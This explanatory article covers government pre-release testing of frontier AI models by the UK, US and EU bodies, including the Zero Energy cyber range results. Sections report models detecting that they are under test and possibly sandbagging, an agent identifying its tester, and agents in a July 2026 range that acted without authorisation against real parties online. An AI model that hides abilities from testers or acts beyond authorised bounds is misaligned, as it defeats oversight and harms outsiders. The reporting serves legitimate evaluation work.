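# Government Testing of AI Models Before Release: Independence, Capture and Testing by Foreign Bodies

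## What government testing before release is, and who does it

In government testing before release, a public body examines a new AI model before its developer makes it available to the public or to customers. The testers look mostly for security dangers, such as whether the model can break into computer networks or help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. The two best-known testing bodies are the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and a centre in the US Commerce Department that has had three names since 2023 and is now called CAISSI. In August 2026 the AI Office, part of the European Commission, gained the legal power to obtain access to models and evaluate them. The companies with the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are American, so when a UK or EU body tests their models, the tester is foreign. People disagree about whether that makes the test more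 or less trustworthy.

### Basic terms

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of tasks, such as writing software, answering medical questions and drafting letters. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a frontier model in 2026, while the frontier models of 2023 no longer qualify.

*Pre-deployment testing* takes place before a developer releases a model to the public or to customers. By May 2026 the US centre had completed more than 40 assessments, including some of models not yet on sale, according to Tom's Hardware (*Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*). Its agreements with developers also provide for assessments after release (CDO Magazine, *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). It also assessed GLM-5.2, which the Chinese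 company Z.ai released in June 2026 as an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download and run it. The timing of tests matters a great deal for open-weight models, because a developer can fix a fault or delay the release beforehand but cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

*Safeguards* are the training, filters and monitoring that make a released model refuse or block dangerous requests. A chatbot may be able to attack a hospital's network and still refuse when a user asks it to. To measure what a model can do, testers therefore often want it without its safeguards. The AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months building a test called Zero Energy, which simulates the computer network of an invented company that produces sensitive commercial research. The Jakarta Post reported in December 2026 that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had completed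 the simulated attack, GPT-6.2 Astra in just over five hours and with no human help. The network had no human defenders, and the models ran without their usual safeguards. AISI described its findings as a lower bound on what the two models can do. The findings don't show how often a customer could get the same help from the released product, which AISI studies separately in its research on how well safeguards prevent misuse.

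### Tests, audits and licences

Zero Energy is a test in the strict sense. It shows what a model can do, and to run the test, the tester needs the model itself and enough computing power and time.

An auditor checks whether a company does what it says, such as running the evaluations it promised, by reading records, inspecting security arrangements and talking to staff. In September 2026 the heads of leading AI companies signed voluntary commitments at the White House that include independent external audits, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*. A company with a dangerous model can still pass an audit, and a company can do badly in one because of sloppy records even though its model is harmless.

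A licence is permission to release a product. For example, a manufacturer may not sell a new drug until a regulator approves it. AISI, CAISSI and the AI Office do not license frontier models. The European Commission comes nearest, because it can restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases, as etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) describes. But the Commission has to act to stop a model, whereas a product that needs a licence stays off the market until the regulator grants one.

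One body can do more than one of these things in turn. On 29 August 2026 the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information. One set was close to an audit, asking about safety, security, outside evaluations of models and monitoring after release. Mondaq explained in *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* that the office can evaluate the model itself if the answers are insufficient.

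The Associated Press, in *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, compared AI testing with crash tests. The US road-safety agency crashes cars carrying dummies into walls, publishes the data and prescribes national standards. CAISI is also meant to help write standards, but those standards are voluntary, as are the agreements under which it tests models.

### How the bodies came about

The British government acted first. It set up a Frontier AI Taskforce, which became the AI Safety Institute, and launched the institute in 2023 at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, according to the AI Security Institute's *Apply to join AISI*. The institute says it exists because the government needed people with technical knowledge of AI close to its centre. Also in 2023, President Biden created a US AI Safety Institute by executive order. It sat within the National Institute of Standards and Technology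 (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that works on measurement and technical standards. The two institutes worked closely together at first, and NIST's news listings include a pre-deployment test they ran jointly.

The European Commission founded its AI Office while the EU's AI Act was still a proposal. The *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) gave the office the job of developing methods to evaluate general-purpose models and investigating companies that might be breaking the coming law. The office could not use the Act's powers over developers of general-purpose models until 2 August 2026. *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), by WSGR Data Advisor, lists those powers as requests for documents, access to models for evaluation, orders to reduce risks, and fines.

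In 2025 the British and American institutes both dropped "safety" from their names. Peter Kyle, then the British technology secretary, announced in Munich on 14 February that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that the new name better fitted a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The government also gave the institute a new team on criminal misuse, in partnership with the Home Office.

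The American change was more political. On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches 'Safety' in AISI Rebrand* reprinted the centre's new task list, which includes voluntary agreements with developers and tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks. The centre is also meant to represent US interests against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. Tom's Hardware judged a year later that the centre's core work, evaluating frontier models for security risks, had stayed largely the same.

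On 22 July 2026, the Cabinet Office announced in *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) that the Prime Minister was dividing the science and technology department's functions among other departments and moving AISI to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government. On 29 September, President Trump signed an executive order that told federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The order keeps the existing legal definition of AI, as Space.com reported in *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'*, so the new term covers the same technologies.

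That order is very probably why CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The new name was in use by 12 October, when CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report of plans to move three of the centre's senior officials. The tasks now listed on NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* match those of June 2025 almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

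| Testing body | Where it sits | Founded | Legal basis | Tests before release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute (AISI), UK | Cabinet Office; until July 2026 the science and technology department | 2023 | No statute of its own | Yes, in collaboration with developers |
| CAISSI, US | NIST, in the Commerce Department | 2023 | No statute as of May 2026; President Trump revoked the founding executive order of 2023 in January 2025 | Yes, under voluntary agreements |
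| AI Office, EU | European Commission, in the directorate-general for communications networks and technology | 2024 | Commission decision of January 2024; powers from the AI Act | Has power to evaluate models; the Commission was still building test environments in September 2026 |

Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported that the Commission can evaluate models before release. In mid-September, however, the Commission was still in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about secure environments in which it could examine the most advanced models itself, and etailment described those environments as work in progress. Most documented pre-deployment testing by public bodies has so far been British or American. Japan, Singapore and South Korea also set up AI safety institutes in 2024.

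None of the three bodies in the table is independent of the executive in the way that many central banks are. The British Prime Minister could move AISI between departments in a general reorganisation of government. The AI Office works under its directorate's annual management plan. The Associated Press calls CAISI an independent division of the Commerce Department, but its acting director in November 2026 also headed its parent agency, NIST.

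### Which way a tester might lean

*Regulatory capture* occurs when a public body comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. It can happen without bribery. Suppose a testing body relies on a developer's goodwill for access to each new model, and it finds something embarrassing in the current one. Its staff may soften the wording of their findings to keep access to the next model, and may not think of this as a favour.

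All three bodies have some reason to stay on good terms with industry, as their founding papers and official announcements show. NIST describes CAISI as industry's primary point of contact within the US government. The Commission's 2024 decision gives the AI Office the additional task of supporting the faster development of trustworthy AI and the competitiveness of the European economy. In the UK, the press release on AISI's change of name, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, also announced an agreement with Anthropic, whose models governments test, on using AI to help the economy grow. The governments asking for the tests therefore also want the industry to thrive, though none of this is evidence that any tester has distorted a result.

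*Favouritism* is a narrower fault, in which a government or testing body treats one developer better or worse than another for reasons unrelated to the risk of its models. The US centre came close to this in April 2026, when Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, lost the post of director after four days. Tom's Hardware, citing the Washington Post, reported that White House officials were worried about his ties to Anthropic. Burns had given up his shares in the company to take the job. The administration was also in an open dispute with Anthropic, which the Pentagon had designated a supply-chain risk in March after the company refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons. One can read the dismissal as a precaution against a director who might favour Anthropic, or as a sign that the government would not tolerate anyone connected with a company it disliked. No test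 result was involved, but other developers, and Anthropic itself, could reasonably wonder how even-handed the centre's next tests would be.

A tester can favour the developer or its own government, and critics of CAISSI fear both. In November 2026 the Associated Press, citing two former officials, said the centre's staff had been told to report informally to a White House office. Some critics worried that politics would shape decisions on matters such as bioweapons, and that the centre's findings might be altered or muted in deference to the technology companies. Others thought closeness to the president might bring the centre more prominence and money.

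A *foreign tester*, a testing body that belongs to a country other than the developer's, avoids some of these pressures. The White House cannot dismiss AISI's director, and AISI is not involved in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. But a foreign tester has its own government, which also hopes for investment and growth, and it has less power over the developer than the developer's home government does. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that AISI would not get access to new models from either company.

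Being foreign does not make a tester neutral. CAISI is the foreign tester when it tests a Chinese model, and its instructions are to look for back doors and malign foreign influence in adversaries' systems and to work for US dominance of international standards. The Chinese developer Z.ai would have grounds to doubt the fairness of such a test even if every measurement were correct. American developers could have similar but milder doubts about the EU's AI Office, whose tasks include supporting European competitiveness. CAISI also has orders to guard American technology against burdensome regulation by foreign governments, so if a British or European tester makes trouble for an American developer, the US government may take the developer's side.

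## How a test is carried out

Most tests of frontier models follow the same steps. The testing body chooses the risks to look for, gets the model from its developer, and gives it tasks under conditions that bring out its abilities. It scores the results, compares them with those of earlier models and human experts, and reports to the developer, ideally while there is still time to fix something. Cyber tests have a detailed public record, especially AISI's Zero Energy test, whose results AISI published in December 2026.

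### Choosing the risks

AISI tests whether models could be misused in cyber, chemical and biological attacks, whether they can act on their own, and how strong their safeguards are. It has run such evaluations since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Developers also run similar tests themselves. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report for that generation of models, covers biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, which roughly means a model's ability to help build better models.

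Cyber attacks are the easiest of these risks to test realistically, because a tester can build a computer network, let the model attack it and see whether the attack works. Testers can't let a model help make a real nerve agent, so for biological and chemical weapons they rely more on questions and on harmless parts of laboratory work. Experts then have to judge how much the model's answers would help someone who wanted to do harm.

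Loss of control means a model acts against the wishes of the people running it and they can't easily stop it. Testers look for the abilities a model would need to do this. RepliBench, a set of scored tasks that AISI published in April 2025, measures how close models are to copying themselves without human help. A high score would show that a model has this ability, but not whether it would use it.

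### Getting the model, with and without safeguards

A developer usually keeps the model on its own servers and gives testers access to it there, on terms the two sides negotiate. The developer can keep adjusting the model, its safeguards and the tools around it until the day of release, so the version tested may differ from the one customers get. Strictly speaking, the results apply only to the version tested.

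Testers ideally want to test a model both with and without its safeguards. Testing without them shows what the model could do for someone who had stolen it or found a way round its refusals, while testing with them shows how much work it takes to get dangerous help from the product. A very capable model with strong safeguards may be less dangerous to the public than a weaker model with hardly any, and a tester who has seen only one version of each can't tell which is more dangerous.

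### Elicitation

Elicitation means getting a model to show the most it can do. A language model by itself only reads and writes text. To attack a network, it needs a program around it, often called scaffolding, that carries out its commands and returns the results. The tester chooses this program, its tools, the wording of the task and the number of attempts. The tester also sets a limit on tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes and that developers charge for. A poor choice on any of these lowers the score.

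Someone who sees only a low score can't easily tell whether the model lacked the ability or the tester set it up badly. A tester who wanted to please a developer could therefore put in less effort and truthfully report a low score, and outsiders would have little chance of noticing. Publishing the testing tools partly addresses this problem. AISI has released its evaluation framework as open-source software so that other people can examine and reuse the method, although they would still need access to the model to repeat the test.

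### Scoring and comparison

The simplest cyber tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to break into a deliberately weak system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Scoring is easy because the text is either right or wrong. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes AISI's suite of 95 narrow cyber tasks at four levels of difficulty. On the expert tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had an average pass rate of 71.4 per cent, compared with 68.6 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and 52.4 per cent for the older GPT-5.4.

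Such comparisons are valid only when the models are tested under the same conditions. An earlier account of the Mythos Preview test, AppSec Adventures' *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), reported a score of 73 per cent on expert-level challenges, probably for a different set of tasks or under different settings. A reader who compared that score with GPT-5.5's 71.4 per cent would wrongly rank Mythos Preview above GPT-5.5.

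Short challenges also leave out much of what makes a real attack hard. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, criticised them as unrealistic and too simple, and said they represented defenders' monitoring poorly. He said AISI had moved to building its own cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with several operating systems and defensive software. On a range, the model has to link many steps, and the tester can score how far it got as well as whether it reached the goal.

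Testers also compare models with human experts by estimating how long a skilled person would need for each task, then seeing which tasks a model can finish alone. Measured this way, the length of the narrow cyber tasks that frontier models can complete has been doubling every few months. The AI Security Institute found in May 2026 that recent models had exceeded its earlier trends.

### Telling the developer

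Developers can act on a finding only if testers give them enough detail. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes joint work on safeguards against biological misuse and CAISI's July 2025 examination of ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate websites and a computer for its user. Early access helped CAISI's team understand how the system worked, and the team later attacked the released product. The team found two new security flaws. At first it thought attackers could not use them, but after further analysis it built an attack that worked about half the time.

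OpenAI describes rapid exchanges with the testers to resolve such flaws. The company wants to promote this partnership, but its account is easier to believe because it is unflattering to its own product. The account also shows that a test's findings can depend heavily on when the tester stops, since CAISI would have reported two harmless flaws if it had stopped after its first analysis.

### Zero Energy

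AISI wanted Zero Energy to be a test that current models would fail. Its technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), says the test was meant to find out whether a model can discover and use a way into a company network by itself when nobody has deliberately left one open. AISI's earlier ranges had contained a planted weakness. AISI worked on Zero Energy with SpecterOps, a US security company, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's authority on cyber defence. The NCSC reviewed the design and did not find a complete route to the goal, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

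The simulated company has three separately managed groups of accounts and computers, one for corporate work, one for managing the systems and one for research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* lists some of the protections from the technical report: staff use single sign-on, administrators have their own workstation, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and software on the machines monitors them for attacks.

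The model started on a machine connected to the network but had no login details for the network. Its goal was to gain administrative control of the research systems. According to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*, it had to prove this by submitting the password hash (a scrambled form of the password) for the research administrator's account, and only the correct hash counted as a success. AISI told the model the goal but gave no hints. It ran the tests offline and monitored the models separately to keep them within bounds.

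AISI tested three OpenAI models without their cyber safeguards. Mathur reports the numbers of runs in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, and Help Net Security reports the times and costs.

| Model | Tested before or after release? | Runs solved | Median time per solve | Median cost per solve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Before, on 10–13 November 2026 | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
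| GPT-6 Astra | Very probably after; released in September 2026 | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Very probably after; released in July 2026 | None | – | – |

An unrelated infrastructure problem cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. The dates for GPT-6.2 Astra come from Diario TI, and OpenAI published that model's system card on 17 November. The timing for the other two models follows from the history of the range. AISI began its series of harder ranges after a test in April and spent five months on this one, Zero Energy, so it is very unlikely to have been ready before mid-September.

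GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, as much text as several hundred novels. A customer would pay $168 for those tokens at OpenAI's public prices.

Many press reports gave a much shorter time than the median of 15.4 hours. The Jakarta Post wrote that GPT-6.2 Astra took "just over five hours", and Engadget ran the headline *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. According to the Engadget article, the fastest of the twelve runs took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both figures are correct, but the median is the better guide to how long one attempt would take. The fastest run matters more if an attacker can afford many attempts at once and needs only one to succeed quickly.

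How the models succeeded may matter more than the time. They formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on any earlier range. OpenAI had already rated both Astra models Critical for cybersecurity under its own framework. OpenAI's *path to astra* gives one of the two conditions for that level as the ability to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, knowing only the general goal. Zero Energy is close to a direct test of this condition, so AISI, a public body, had independent evidence for OpenAI's judgement of its own models.

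AISI listed many caveats. The most serious was a configuration error in a router, which let the models reach protected internal systems from their starting machine. The models still had no passwords, but they began further inside the network than AISI had intended. The result is therefore little evidence of whether they could have broken in from outside. AISI plans to correct the error and to test two starting positions next time, one outside the network and one inside.

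The test had other limitations. The range had automated protection but no security team, human or AI, to notice an attack and respond. One Windows protection was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was small and had no cloud services or real users. AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

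According to Help Net Security, Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the result did not prove that AI can reliably compromise any well-defended organisation or evade a capable security team. He also thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own, given the security practices the NCSC commonly sees. Both statements fit the evidence, because many real networks have weaker protections than Zero Energy had, though some also have people watching them.

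### The 32-step range

Eight months earlier, AISI's hardest published result had come from The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The attack has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control, and AISI estimated that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, was the first model to finish it. AppSec Adventures reports that the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI published its results on 13 April. Soon afterwards, GPT-5.5 became the second model to finish the simulation, in 2 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the difference between three successes and two could easily be due to chance.

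AISI concluded in April that Mythos Preview could exploit systems with weak security, as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. Success in every completed run on a harder network is a large advance on that result.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) covers only OpenAI models, so it doesn't show that they are more dangerous than Anthropic's. The paper says that AISI expects to test other developers' models later. Until then, only OpenAI has a headline about solving AISI's hardest test, which might help its sales or bring it unwelcome attention from regulators. The order in which a testing body tests models can thus unintentionally put one company in a special position.

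### How long testers get

AISI ran the Zero Energy tests of GPT-6.2 Astra within four days, finishing four days before OpenAI published the system card. It may have had the model for longer to run other tests. Twelve runs at the median time would have taken about 185 hours one after another, and four days have only 96, so AISI must have run several at once. It could do this because the range was ready before the model arrived.

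With only a few days to test a model, testers cannot build a new test to suit it. They have to guess months ahead what the next models will be able to do. AISI guessed wrong when it expected that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, and its range turned out to be too easy for the new models. If a range instead fails to test a model's particular strength, the testers may not find out before release.

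Time limits also affect the score. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all eleven completed runs, but half of those runs took at least 42.6 hours. If AISI had stopped every run after 40 hours, it would have recorded at most five successes. With a limit of a few hours, it would probably have recorded none, and GPT-6 Astra would have looked no better than GPT-5.6 Sol. A published score therefore means little unless the time and token limits are reported with it.

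### A floor and not a ceiling

Completing a task shows that a model can do at least that much, but a failure shows only that the model did not succeed with the tools, budget and attempts it was given. AISI therefore treats its Zero Energy findings as a lower bound, because better scaffolding, a bigger budget or human guidance could all improve the results.

The models succeeded twelve times out of twelve, so the test also could not measure the upper limit of their ability. A much stronger model would get the same score and differ only in speed and cost. But the router error gave the models an advantage that a real attacker might have had to work for, and the lack of a security team also helped them. The results show the minimum that the models can do once inside a network like this one, but could overestimate what they can do against a company with a good security team.

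A low score does not prove that a model is safe, though developers and ministers may read it that way. Suppose a model can carry out a dangerous task in one attempt out of ten. If the tester makes ten attempts, the chance that all of them fail is 0.9 to the power of ten, or about 35 per cent. In that case the tester would report that the model never succeeded, while criminals who made a few hundred attempts would very probably succeed at least once. More runs reduce this problem but take more time and computing power.

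GPT-5.6 Sol failed Zero Energy every time, but that does not make it harmless. GPT-5.5, an earlier model from the same company, had already taken over the weakly defended network in The Last Ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol very probably could too. A cyber test also does not measure whether a model could help someone make biological weapons. And people may find better ways of using a model months after its release, even if the developer has not changed it.

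Safeguards are a further complication, because a capable model can be reasonably safe to release as long as they hold. This protection may not last long, since a developer can't enforce safeguards on a copy of an open-weight model that runs on someone else's computer. Haigh pointed to AISI's finding that open-weight models lag the frontier by four to six months, and expected open models with cyber abilities comparable to Astra's during 2027.

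### When a model recognises the test

A model may behave differently if it notices that it is being tested. AISI put OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in a sandbox, which is a closed-off part of a computer system. AISI reported that, despite its countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, worked out who was operating it and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. An agent that can find out this much could presumably also work out that its task is an evaluation.

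A model that recognizes it is being tested can undermine some kinds of test more than others. In Zero Energy, a model can't fake the correct password hash, so a success counts whether or not the model knew the network was simulated. A failure is harder to interpret because the model might have held back, which testers call sandbagging. This is another reason to treat a score as a lower bound on the model's ability.

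Tests of behaviour are affected more when a model can detect that it is being tested. A model may refuse a dangerous request or stay within its instructions only because it has detected the test. The error can also run the other way, since a model that treats its surroundings as simulated might do things it would avoid in the real world. Testers can make the setting more realistic and check the model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test. Neither method fully solves the problem, because a model may detect a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

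### Containing the test

The most realistic test settings are also the most dangerous to other people. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) compared a new cyber range with an existing one by running seven models on the two ranges, for a total of 122 runs. The agents had access to the open internet, and some of the models' safety filters were off. AISI chose these permissive conditions to see what the models could do.

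On 28 July AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems. In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent had acted against real people and organisations on the live internet without authorisation from anyone at AISI. AISI's *Incident Report*, published a week later, calls the activity sustained and potentially harmful. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the agents had been active for some time before that.

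AISI deserves credit for being open about the incident and responding quickly once it knew. But it had known for years that agents need containment, and in August 2025 it had published a toolkit for testing them safely. The incident also shows why testers need many runs. Agents misbehaved in about 8 per cent of runs, so a tester who made only five would more likely than not have seen nothing wrong.

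To prevent such incidents, a tester can cut the internet connection, as AISI did for Zero Energy. But a model that can't look things up or download software may do worse in the test than it would for a real attacker. Testers who keep the connection open have to watch the agents closely enough to stop them in time.

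## How testing bodies get access to unreleased models

A testing body cannot buy or download an unreleased model, so the developer has to provide access. AISI and CAISI rely on voluntary agreements with developers. Since August 2026 the US government has also had a voluntary framework for reviewing the most capable models. Only the EU's AI Office can demand access by law. How much a tester can learn also depends on how much of the model the developer opens up.

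### Levels of access

A tester with the same access as a customer can only send requests to a model with its safeguards on and read the answers. Other kinds of test need more access than this.

| What the tester gets | What it makes possible | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Requests and answers, safeguards on | Measuring what a customer could get from the product | CAISI's attack on the released ChatGPT Agent |
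| Requests and answers, safeguards reduced or removed | Measuring what the model could do for a thief, or for someone who got round its refusals | AISI's Zero Energy tests |
| The model's internal reasoning | Looking for signs that the model suspects a test or is holding back | Developers and public bodies seldom disclose this |
| Versions from different stages of training, source code, training data, monitoring systems | Checking how a behaviour arose and whether the developer would notice it | OpenAI's agreements with four private evaluators |
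| The weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | Running the model on the tester's own machines, retraining it and studying its inner workings | Any open-weight model, such as GLM-5.2 |

The right level of access depends on the question. For Zero Energy, AISI needed models without cyber safeguards but did not need the weights, because a correct password hash proved success. A tester who suspects a model is hiding an ability would want more access, such as permission to retrain the model and see whether the ability appears.

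Developers have good reason to be careful, since anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without its safeguards. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, warns that federal systems holding sensitive details about models could attract attackers.

Some private evaluators now get more access than public bodies are known to get. In November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, four organisations that study AI models. Their permitted access includes source code, training data and discussions with the engineers responsible, according to IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would catch them. But OpenAI chose these evaluators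 itself, and companies can limit such evaluators' access or stop using them, as the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) notes.

### Voluntary agreements

The US AI Safety Institute signed its first agreements in August 2024, with Anthropic and OpenAI. They provided for access to each company's major new models before and after public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Both were memoranda of understanding, which are not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*).

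The institute, renamed CAISI, later renegotiated both agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities (MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*). In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the total to five companies, which did not include Meta.

The announcement of the new agreements, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, gives the best public account of what they allow:

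- CAISI can evaluate models before release, assess them again afterwards and do other research on them.
- Developers "frequently" provide models with reduced or removed safeguards.
- Evaluators from other parts of the government may take part, and a group of experts from several agencies, the TRAINS Taskforce, gives regular feedback.
- Testing can take place in classified settings, which matters for tests that use secret knowledge about weapons or about weaknesses in government systems.

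The word "frequently" describes a common practice rather than a requirement, so a developer can apparently still offer only the version with its safeguards on. The announcement does not mention internal reasoning or weights, though the agreements could go further. One stated purpose of the agreements is to give the government a clear understanding of the state of international AI competition, so a developer that gives CAISI access is also helping the government compare American models with foreign ones.

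CAISI did not control the publicity either. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that CAISI was instructed to take the announcement down shortly after it went up, while the White House was working on an executive order about testing (Axios' *AI+ Government*).

AISI has no statutory power to demand a model either, so its access depends on what each developer agrees to, model by model if need be. That access can still be deep, as it was for the Zero Energy tests. In return, AISI can build tests that developers don't have and report flaws to them in time to fix. Developers also have their own reasons to cooperate. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* quoted Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying in September 2026 that working closely with safety institutes in the US, the UK and elsewhere would become more important as models became more capable.

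Under such agreements either side can refuse at any time. A developer that refuses loses some goodwill and the chance to have outsiders find its mistakes, and it may have to explain itself to the press. A government may also ask a developer to refuse. In September 2026, according to Kelly, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from AISI until US authorities had tested them, and AISI had no legal power to require access.

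BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that ten AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere, made a broader promise in Paris in November 2026 to allow some independent testing of their models. Six governments, including those of France and Canada, also signed, but Google, Meta and the governments of the US and China did not. Because the pledge covers only "some" testing, each company can choose the tester, the model and the terms. Nobody has yet said how the signatories will enforce it.

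### What Executive Order 14409 requires

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. The order instructs federal agencies and places no duty on any developer. Section 3, which covers testing, gave three departments 60 days to set up a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework. The departments were the Treasury, the Department of War (acting through the National Security Agency, or NSA) and Homeland Security (acting through its cyber-defence agency, CISA).

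The benchmark measures how good a model is at advanced cyber operations. A model that scores above a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". After consulting other officials, the director of the NSA, an intelligence agency, decides which models qualify. A model that was mediocre at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon would presumably stay below the threshold.

The framework must let developers ask the government whether a model under development is covered. It must also let them give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners", and help the government choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

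The order's 30-day period ends when the trusted partners get the model, not at public release, as many press reports say. If the partners get it two weeks before the public does, the government's access could begin more than six weeks before public release. Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer that gave the government access for only two days would comply with the order.

Section 3 ends with a statement that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing, clearance or permits for new models. A developer can ignore the framework and release a covered model without breaking any rule in the order.

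A developer that joins gets few guarantees. The order sets no deadlines for the government's answers and creates no rights enforceable in court. The law firm Wilson Sonsini points out that developers can do little to challenge a decision that a model is covered, because the record is classified and the order doesn't define a covered model. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the NSA director's power both to set the threshold and to decide which models meet it. It suggests bringing in federally funded research centres, which have secure facilities and don't depend on developers' money, while leaving the final decision to the government.

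The order does not mention CAISI. It only requires the three departments to consult the Commerce Department through the director of NIST, CAISI's parent agency. So since August 2026 the US has had two ways to get access to the same unreleased models. One is CAISI's own agreements, which also cover biological and chemical risks, and the other is a process in which an intelligence agency has the decisive say.

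### The voluntary framework of August 2026

The White House said in early August that it had completed the framework on time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The government has not published the text, so most of what outsiders know about its terms comes from unnamed people who attended briefings or heard about them.

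Axios' *Scoop* (2026) gives the fullest account. The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but it doesn't clearly define either condition. Officials from several parts of the administration take part in the review, during which models stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who uses them. The government encouraged companies to submit models as close to their final form as possible. This makes the results a better guide to what customers will get, but leaves less time to fix any problems the reviewers find.

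Another reported term would limit employees' access to the model during the 30 days. It is unclear from the published accounts whether this means the government's employees or the developer's. Limiting government employees' access would be an ordinary security precaution, but limiting the developer's own employees could set the company back, because it would have to do without its best model for a month while competitors used theirs to write code and run experiments.

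The order contains no exemption for open-weight models, but the framework leaves them out and apparently includes a statement that nothing in it restricts them after release. This gap is serious because developers can't recall open-weight models. A partial defence is that a voluntary American framework could never have reached the strongest open-weight models, many of which are Chinese. "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen," the AI lobbyist Joseph Hoefer said of two of them in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). But American companies also make open-weight models, and they could have joined. Officials told companies in August that they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models (Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*).

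Many smaller companies with less advanced models will probably fall outside the framework, and those not invited to the briefing did not learn its terms. According to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*, such companies could face a complicated choice about whether to opt in. Critics quoted by Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, feared that the government might be quietly deciding who gets a head start. Their fear is reasonable, because early review could give a company contact with officials and a say in who the trusted partners are, but no evidence has emerged that a company has gained an advantage in this way.

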